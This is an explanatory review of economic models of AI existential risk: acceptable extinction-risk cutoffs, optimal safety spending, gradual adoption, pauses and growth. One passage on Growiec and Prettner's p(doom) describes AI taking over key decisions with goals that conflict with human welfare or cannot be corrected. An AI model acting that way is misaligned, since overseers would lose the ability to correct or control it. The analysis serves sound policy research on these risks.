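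With r at 1.5 per cent instead of 2, utility of 7 a year adds up to 7/0.015, or 467, compared with 325 for a society that refuses AI.

Longer lives account for most of this. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff would still be 25.8 per cent. Even a fall in the death rate from 1 to 0.9 per cent, which adds 11 years to life expectancy, would justify a risk of 5.2 per cent, slightly more than the 4.9 per cent justified by raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent.

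Faster growth could justify more extinction risk if AI also saves lives, because the lives risked and the lives saved are in the same units. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not. For one person, dying because of AI is no worse than dying of cancer, so only the total risk of death matters. A summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series of online talks, describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares a similar choice to surgery that might kill a patient but, if it succeeds, gives them many more years in better health.

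A patient risks only their own life, but extinction also prevents the births of everyone who would have lived later. Jones's utilitarian welfare measure includes those people because it adds up utility across everyone who ever lives. In the formula for r, a birth rate half a percentage point higher has the same effect as a death rate half a point lower. The working paper's figure of 29 per cent therefore doesn't separate the value of living longer from the value of having more people. Someone who sees no benefit in a larger population has reason to doubt that figure.

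Houlden shows how far this can go in the model with a yearly risk. If the population also grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = g/(δ − n)

If the annual extinction risk δ is 1 per cent and the population growth rate n is 0.5 per cent, the effective risk is 0.5 per cent a year. If n is as large as δ, society should never turn the AI off, even though extinction eventually becomes almost certain. The growing population makes up for the falling chance that anyone is alive.

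But longer lives can justify a large risk even if the number of births stays the same. In a later version of the yes-or-no model, which Houlden describes, Jones adds up the lifetime utility of each generation and lets people discount their later years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, to a newborn, and one of 200 years is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. If everyone already has as much consumption as they could want, the cutoff is 1 − 50/66.7, or 25 per cent. If people didn't discount their later years at all, doubling life expectancy would justify a 50 per cent risk.

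These figures are for a very large medical advance. They also apply only if the dangerous AI is the only way to get it.

### How the revision changed the figures

The change in the model also changed its results. In his summary of the published article, Jones puts the cutoff for fast growth at 2 per cent or less when γ is 2 or 3, compared with 4.9 per cent for γ = 2 in the working paper. When mortality halves and γ is 3, he gives about 25 per cent, close to the earlier 26.5 per cent. The one-in-three gamble with logarithmic utility remains. In the May 2024 interview with SIEPR, he said that halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4 to 25 per cent.

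The lower cutoff for growth alone probably comes from separating the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts future generations. Later generations would be rich even without AI, so faster growth adds less to total welfare when they receive more weight. The 4.9 per cent figure is therefore best read as one of several small estimates. In every version with γ at 2 or 3, growth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent at most, while doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of about 25 per cent.

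### What the models leave out

Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. His analysis omits several considerations that would change the cutoffs, some by more than the entire gain from growth.

**Harms short of extinction.** Both models assume that survivors get all the benefits of AI and suffer none of its other possible harms, such as wars, engineered pandemics or permanent loss of political control. Including these harms would lower the cutoff. With γ at 2 and fast growth, the gain is so small that a 5 per cent loss of survivors' welfare would cancel it, and society should then accept no risk of extinction. If AI also halved mortality, the same loss would lower the cutoff only from 29 to 25 per cent.

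The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk assumes that consumption grows at the same rate for everyone. If most of the extra income goes to owners of capital, as it does in many models of full automation, the average person gains less utility and the cutoff falls.

The models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people don't see the two as equal and that their view could justify more caution.

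Safety research lowers the actual risk, so an AI that is too dangerous today might later fall below the cutoff. In the yes-or-no model, refusal is permanent. If society can instead wait, a risk below the cutoff may still be too high to accept now. For example, when AI brings fast growth and halves mortality, the cutoff is 29 per cent, so a 20 per cent risk is acceptable in the yes-or-no model. But if waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, the delay would make welfare about 7 per cent higher. Jones says that calculations like his apply once further delay can no longer make AI safer.

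AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Such benefits would considerably raise the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk because, like the risk itself, they are measured in lives.

A single decision-maker can avoid the danger by refusing AI, but a country or company with rivals may not be able to. If a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, refusing gives up the benefits and leaves most of the risk in place. Each competitor may then reasonably accept a risk well above the cutoff for society as a whole. Jones lists competition between AI developers among the questions his work leaves open.

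## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever the danger, and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. He concludes that in most of the cases he considers, a country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States), even if its people care nothing about future generations. The case for spending much more than today is strong, but Jones's largest figures aren't justified at the level of risk he assumes.

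### The comparison with Covid-19

Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their economic activity. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Jones reasons that if AI is at least as dangerous as Covid-19, spending on a similar scale to reduce the risk could be worthwhile.

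He puts little weight on this comparison, because the pandemic was short and 4 per cent may not have been the right amount. In 2020, he and two co-authors estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent. The pandemic's length matters because a 4 per cent loss in a single year averages only 0.4 per cent a year over a decade.

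Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds another difference between Covid-19 and AI in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Covid-19 was clearly killing people, and the cost of limiting it was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what spending would achieve. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, although climate trends are easier to predict. He puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, presumably of GDP.

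### The spending rule

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If V is the discounted utility of the rest of the person's life, the best choice of x maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·V

One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −δ′(x)·V in expected life. Setting these equal and multiplying both sides by x/(c·u′(c)) gives

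x/c = η · δ(x) · V/(c·u′(c))

where η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. The ratio of safety spending to consumption therefore equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption.

For the last term, Jones divides a $10 million value of life by average consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180 years. He takes the risk to be 1 per cent and suggests that η is at least 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower the risk from 1 to 0.9999 per cent. The result is

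0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 is a guess that Jones finds plausible. If the true value were 0.001, the answer would be 0.18 per cent.

### The calibrated model

Effectiveness should change as spending grows, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to money. If z is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP, his risk function is

δ = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ·(1 − ξ)^z]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is a one-time risk of 1 per cent, ten years from now, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk to 0.75 per cent, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5 per cent.

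With γ at 2, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
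| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American.

He then runs the model 10 million times with random values, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 per cent. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. Zero is best when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1 per cent would justify no spending under the other baseline assumptions. Counting the future population raises the average to 18.4 per cent. If he instead leaves out future people and allows risks of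 up to 10 per cent, the average is 20.7 per cent.

### A problem with the baseline result

The baseline result conflicts with the value of life that Jones uses. At $10 million per life, removing an entire 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or roughly 12 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, given GDP per person of about $85,000. It can't make sense to pay 15.8 per cent a year to remove only a third of the risk, because that would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade for a benefit of about $33,000.

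The cause seems to be that the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year. Both the March 2025 paper and Jones's August 2025 slides use this calibration. The next table shows the results when the equation includes the cost of all ten years, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Initial risk | Best yearly spending, Jones's equation | Best yearly spending, counting all ten years of cost |
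|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With this correction, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. The best amount would also be zero in most of the random runs that ignore future people. If future people count, a 1 per cent risk justifies spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year, instead of 29.5 per cent.

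Large spending is therefore justified only if people have some concern for future people, the risk is closer to the survey's 5 or 10 per cent, or safety measures work better than Jones assumes. Lashkari doubts that surveys can establish how large the risk is. He lists possible biases, including overconfidence and sensitivity to question wording, and quotes critics who think the survey's organisers framed it from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

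### How far money lowers the risk

Nobody has measured how much safety a given amount of money buys. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollars spent save lives at a cost of about $25 million per life, well above his $10 million value of a life. Other plausible assumptions give a much lower cost.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate from published figures that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade.

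They propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

1. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe, if it happens, is at least 5 in 9. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
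3. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $9 trillion, more than 20 times Shulman and Thornley's figure. Neither figure is based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of those worlds.

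Most of their $400 billion would go to pandemic defence. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, so their calculation doesn't support spending hundreds of billions on AI alone. They also expect returns to diminish steeply, because governments would fund the best projects first and each success leaves less risk for the next project to remove. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and two measures each halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second removes a quarter of a point.

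Smaller programmes also depend less on extrapolating the value of a statistical life, which is usually estimated from risks of around one in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk of death by five or six times that amount, and Jones's baseline spending would lower it by 33 times.

Whether uncertainty favours more spending depends on what is uncertain. Lashkari raises the possibility that society should choose whatever gives the best result under the worst plausible assumptions. This rule favours spending more if the main doubt is how dangerous AI is, but spending nothing if the main doubt is whether safety work does any good, because in the worst case the money achieves nothing.

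### What the money could buy

In his August 2025 slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion, on reducing the risk. He leaves open how to spend it, asking whether society should slow AI down while investing in safety research, whether developers should concentrate on narrow uses such as medicine, and whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety work. A research field also can't use that much money quickly, because training researchers takes time.

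Spending on reducing the risk could reach any amount if it included slowing AI down, because the lost output would count as a cost, as it did during the pandemic. But the decision about how much to spend would then no longer be separate from the decision about how fast to develop AI. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, whereas in Jones's model income growth is given and society buys safety separately.

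Money could also save lives in other ways. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that the best charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. This is a strong objection for donors who want to save as many lives as possible anywhere in the world. It is weaker for a government deciding how to protect its own citizens, which is what US agencies use the $10 million figure for.

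### When the risk doesn't end after a decade

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently takes away human control. They break it into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃)·p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. Its goals may then conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they may be good at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change (p₄). If each probability is one half, p(doom) is 19 per cent.

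The formula helps compare ways to spend the money. Starting from those values, halving the chance of bad initial goals lowers p(doom) only to 16 per cent, because good goals may still go wrong later. Halving the chance of a takeover lowers it to 9 per cent. But Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. Money spent on keeping people in charge would therefore also reduce the expected gains from AI.

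In Jones's model, the danger passes after one period. Growiec and Prettner also consider risks that build up for as long as AI runs the economy, such as pollution or a gradual loss of human purpose. Ten years of spending wouldn't be enough to address risks of that kind.

Some of their numbers are extreme. With γ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI that raises growth to 30 per cent a year, society should accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 per cent. (Their text gives the first limit as 0.0028 per cent, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

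The lower limit depends on a very high value of life. Their results imply that life becomes worthless only when consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones used 6 for his stop-or-go cutoffs. With a value of 6, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 per cent. A value as high as 430 also makes almost any safety spending look worthwhile, so their paper adds little independent support for a particular budget.

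### Actual spending

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, used grant databases to estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted 2025 New York Times article, reports this estimate and compares it with the $300 billion a year that Jones considers justified. Grant databases may miss much of the safety work that AI companies fund themselves, and the total has probably changed since 2024. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund directed about 86 per cent of its roughly $34 million in 2025 grants, or about $29 million, to AI work.

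Even if actual spending is several times McAleese's estimate, it is tiny compared with the value of the lives at stake. The table shows how much each budget would have to lower the risk to break even, counting only the benefit to Americans alive today, at $10 million per life and without discounting.

| Total spending | Necessary fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
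| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% of US GDP a year for ten years | 1 in 1,200 |
| 15.8% of US GDP a year for ten years | 1 in 75 |

Spending an extra $1 billion would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk very slightly. To be worthwhile, spending 1 per cent of GDP for a decade would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. This is possible, but nobody has yet shown how to do it.

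## The case for slower adoption

Society can also lower the risk by developing or using a dangerous technology more slowly, which means giving up some growth. Jones studied this choice in *Life and Growth* (2013, final version 2016), well before he wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*. He found that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the fastest possible rate, and may even fall to zero, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer.

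### Why richer societies may choose safety

In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the whole generation. It is worth the risk as long as

g > v(c) · π/(1 − π)

where v(c) is again the value of a year of life relative to consumption.

If γ is 2, v is 6 today and research adds 2 per cent to consumption, a generation should accept a risk of up to 0.33 per cent. Once consumption has doubled, v is 13 and the limit falls to 0.15 per cent. If the risk stays at 0.2 per cent, research should stop when people are about 1.6 times as rich as today. With logarithmic utility, it should stop only when they are over 50 times as rich. If γ is below 1, v stays constant and research can continue forever.

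Much research saves lives instead of endangering them, so Jones also builds a fuller model in which scientists and workers produce either ordinary consumption or life-saving goods, such as medicines, airbags and pollution filters. The higher γ is, the faster the value of life rises as people get richer. Preventable deaths also become fewer as people get richer, at a rate that depends on ε, the percentage fall in mortality when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1 per cent.

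If γ is greater than 1 + ε, the rising value of life wins. Society should then move an ever larger share of its people into saving lives, and consumption grows in the long run at

g_c = ḡ · [1 + ε(1 + k)] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k)]

Here ḡ is how fast consumption would grow if the share of people in each of the two sectors stayed fixed, and k is ḡ divided by population growth. If ḡ is 2 per cent, population grows by 1 per cent, ε is 0.29 and γ is 2, consumption should grow by only about 0.9 per cent a year. Total output still grows by 2 per cent, because a rising share of it is life-saving goods.

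The value of 0.29 for ε comes from American data for 1960 to 2007, when mortality fell by 1.2 per cent a year and health spending rose by 4.1 per cent. It is probably too high, because Jones credits health spending with the entire fall in mortality. With a value of 0.29, consumption growth should slow if γ is above about 1.3. Most estimates of γ are higher than that, but some are below 1. Two studies found that, over time, the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, which implies a γ of about 2.

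American research spending has also shifted toward health, as Jones's model predicts. Health's share rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007. Jones notes that health research may have followed the growth of health spending, which could have other causes.

Consumption growth stops in the roulette model because every advance brings a new danger. In the fuller model, mortality depends only on how much society spends on saving lives, so growth can continue at a slower rate. The roulette model is closer to what people fear from AI, but it assumes everyone knows the size of the risk.

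### Waiting to learn whether a technology is dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that doesn't know whether a new technology is dangerous but can find out over time. Their model works as follows:

1. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
2. There is a probability μ that the new technology will cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster has a constant chance h of arriving each year, however many sectors have switched.
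3. After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology does damage each year equal to D times its output. It should switch back, but with probability q it can't.
4. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, so μ falls.

Let N be a sector's yearly output with the new technology and O its output with the old one. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

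N − O > μ·h·q · [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)·N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ·h·q is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss in that case, which is all future output from the old technology plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output. The old and new technologies grow at rates g_O and g_N, and ρ is the discount rate.

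Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 per cent, twice a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to include lesser disasters as well. They set h at 5 per cent, q at one half and the discount rate at 4 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and both technologies start out equally productive. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The table applies their rule to sectors with different levels of damage.

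| Damage as a multiple of output (D) | Years before switching, new technology improves 2.6% a year | Years before switching, new technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 29 | 37 |
| 3 | 35 | 48 |
| 5 | 43 | 59 |

Sectors should adopt the technology in order of how much harm it could do there, starting with the least. When the damage is large, society should also wait longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damage grows as fast as the technology does. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them.

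This second result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows by 3.8 per cent a year has a present value of 500 units, compared with 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent. At 6 per cent, the result reverses for all the sectors in the table. Even the most harmful sector should then adopt the faster technology after 24 years and the slower one after 31. The result also reverses when damage is smaller than the output of the new technology, although gradual adoption is still best.

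The model can't directly address explosive growth either, because the future would have infinite value unless the discount rate were higher than the growth rate. It also treats damage as lost output, with every extra unit of output worth the same. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that extinction may not fit this description. Their case for gradual adoption is therefore stronger than their case for longer delays for faster technologies, because the case for gradual adoption requires only that damage may be hard to undo and that waiting provides information.

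### Why firms switch too early

A firm considers only the damage it would suffer itself. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. In one of their simulations, the damage to a firm is the square root of the damage to society, so a sector that would do damage worth four times its output behaves as if the figure were two. With the slower technology, the sector switches after 29 years instead of 40.

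A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right rate equals the expected damage that firms ignore:

tax = μ·h·q · (D − D_firm)/(ρ − g_N) · N

In the example, the tax would be about 20 per cent of the sector's output after 29 years and 12 per cent after 40. It falls because society's worry about a disaster fades faster than the technology improves.

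A single tax rate for all sectors is easier to administer, but it can't change the order in which they adopt AI. If a social media company would bear little of the damage it causes and a hospital would bear most of its own, the social media company adopts first at any tax rate. A single rate works perfectly only if the sectors where AI is most dangerous to society are also those where it is most dangerous to the firms using it.

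The government could instead ban the new technology in the most harmful sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide when to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. The ban can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, but firms outside it still switch too early, so combining the ban with a tax is better.

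Both policies require some knowledge of which uses are most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is realistic and point to the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But sector limits help only if the danger comes from how people use AI. They would do little about a system that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it.

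### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger merely by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harms only by using AI. He finds that early adoption then has an extra benefit because it reveals harms sooner.

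His model has two periods. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, AI would be worth adopting only if the chance of harm was below 20 per cent.

Now suppose that using AI everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that people can stop using it if it is. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.5. But there is a 70 per cent chance of learning that AI is safe, which makes the second period worth 0.63. Society should therefore adopt AI to find out. This is true up to a risk of about 32 per cent. (A sign error in Gans's manuscript would make the limit 46 per cent.)

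If adoption is permanent, society has to be more careful. In the same example, it should adopt AI everywhere at once only if the chance of harm is below about 12 per cent. At 20 per cent, it should start with half of the possible uses. The next table shows how the opportunity to learn changes adoption in the first period. Optimists are those who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more about it, and pessimists are those who would not.

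| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Lab tests work best when lab conditions resemble real use, as with many medical products, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a short trial might show that AI makes students less motivated but miss the new ways of learning they would find over several years.

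Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a form of lab learning they call "beta testing". According to Gans, they compare what a developer gains from testing with what society gains, under several kinds of regulation. If the developer gains less than society, it will test too little unless regulation gives it a reason to test more. Their model doesn't explicitly cover how fast society should adopt AI, but it suggests that a regulator could require evidence of safety without waiting for widespread use.

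Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then try to limit. His argument for early use is much weaker for extinction, because in his model society always survives to learn from the damage. Early use might still help if people could learn from weaker systems what stronger ones would do, but they would have to learn it before the disaster. In separate work, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand, but this can't apply to extinction because nobody would survive to sue.

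### How much a pause would have to achieve

Houlden extends Jones's model to include a pause before society starts using a dangerous AI. The AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year and initially brings a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. During a six-month pause, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and safety work lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent.

In Houlden's results, the pause improves welfare only when the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent. In the other cases, delaying growth reduces welfare more than the added safety increases it, and the value of the future falls by up to around 0.4 per cent.

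Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if the risk keeps falling for as long as the pause lasts. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 per cent. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell rapidly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that his code had sometimes failed to find the best solution. His corrected code finds that a pause is also worthwhile for some other parameter values. His post still contains the original table, which understates the case for pausing.

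A simpler calculation shows what a one-year wait would have to achieve. It uses values from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, though neither Jones nor Houlden makes it. Suppose that γ is 2 and that AI would immediately bring a singularity, with a one-time extinction risk of 5 per cent. The average person's yearly utility is 6 now and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Society discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, and mortality of 1 per cent a year raises the total discount rate to 2 per cent.

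1. If society adopts AI now, expected utility this year is 0.95 × 7, or 6.65. If it waits, utility is 6. Waiting therefore costs 0.65.
2. For those who survive, the future with AI is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Each percentage point of risk that society removes is therefore worth 3.5.
3. Waiting pays if it lowers the risk by at least 0.65/3.5, or about 0.2 percentage points.

If AI would also halve mortality, people lose more by waiting. The future with AI is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, so removing a percentage point of risk is worth 4.67. But during the year of waiting, 0.5 per cent of people die whom AI would have saved. Allowing for the 5 per cent chance that AI would have killed them anyway, each of them loses 443, which adds about 2.2 to the loss from waiting and brings the total to 2.87. The risk must therefore fall by about 0.6 percentage points to justify the wait.

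A year's wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 5 to 4.8 per cent, or to 4.4 per cent if AI would also halve mortality. Houlden assumes that six months of safety work removes 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, which here would be 0.25 or 0.5 percentage points. That would justify a six-month pause if AI only made people richer, even with γ at 2. This is hard to reconcile with Houlden's finding that a six-month pause helps only when curvature is low. His models differ from this calculation in several ways, such as by letting society turn the AI off later, but his six-month results still warrant caution.

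The calculation also assumes that utility has an upper bound. If γ were 1, infinite consumption would have infinite value, and the same comparison would be impossible. People would lose less by postponing an AI that raised growth to 10 per cent than by postponing a singularity, because that AI would make them only slightly richer in its first year.

### Whether waiting would lower the risk

Nobody has measured how much safer a year's wait would make AI. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety. If researchers need access to the most advanced systems to find their flaws, a pause that comes too early could achieve little and could make a later, more useful pause harder to arrange. If rivals continue during the pause, most of the danger may remain.

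The strongest reason against a long delay is that people would die whom AI could have saved. If AI would halve mortality, each year of delay would mean about 1.7 million additional deaths in a country of 340 million people. However, this number depends on how soon AI could bring about such medical progress, and on whether safer kinds of AI could achieve some of it during the delay.

Calls for a pause have usually included plans for using the time. The 2023 open letter that Gans quotes asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would oversee.

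In 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower development, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two". With the values above, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if safety work in that time lowered a 5 per cent risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the reduction would have to be about 1.25 points, or a quarter of the risk.

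## The case that faster growth can lower total risk

Delaying new technology lowers total risk only if the world is reasonably safe in the meantime. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a society that stopped developing technology would have to live with them indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress therefore often improves humanity's chance of long-term survival, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

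Their paper grew out of one that Aschenbrenner (2020) wrote alone. In his model, existential risk rises as technology advances and then falls. He suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend heavily on safety. Carl Sagan made this older idea famous, but the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its supporters mostly assert it without a strong defence. Both papers propose an economic argument for it.

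### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If humanity takes 100 years to pass through a range of technologies that carries a 0.2 per cent risk each year, the total risk is 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the passage takes 50 years and the total risk is 9.5 per cent.

In general, the chance of survival is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

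Here δ(A) is the yearly risk at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves X. People living through the acceleration might still see it as a mistake, because the more dangerous technologies would arrive sooner.

Faster growth can lower total risk only if the danger eventually fades. At a constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 14 per cent, and over a long enough time catastrophe is certain, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference to long-run survival. Permanent stagnation at any risky level of technology also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924, when the yearly risk was perhaps much lower. Humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end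 in disaster.

### Why richer societies may choose more safety

To explain why the danger might fade, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. If society could consume A and actually consumes a fraction x of it, the yearly risk is

δ = δ₀ · A^a · x^b

where δ₀ is a constant. The exponent a measures how quickly new technology adds danger when policy stays the same, and b measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger than both a and 1. In their simulation, a is 1 and b is 2, so when technology doubles, the risk doubles if people consume all the gains. If they keep their old consumption and put the gains into safety, the risk halves.

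Giving up 1 per cent of consumption lowers the risk by b per cent. At the best choice, the cost and the benefit of doing so are equal:

c·u′(c) = b · δ · V

V is the expected value of humanity's future, discounted at the planner's rate. In a poor society the left side is larger even when people consume everything, so the planner sacrifices no consumption and the risk grows with technology. The value of life relative to consumption rises with income, as in Jones's models, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption and the risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists also use the term "Kuznets curve" for pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop.

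Humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough, which depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, V has an upper limit while c·u′(c) keeps shrinking, so δ has to shrink as well, and it does so fast enough. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the risk eventually falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, which is too slow. With the simulation's other values, the chance of survival would halve each time the elapsed time doubled. If γ is below 1, the risk levels off above zero.

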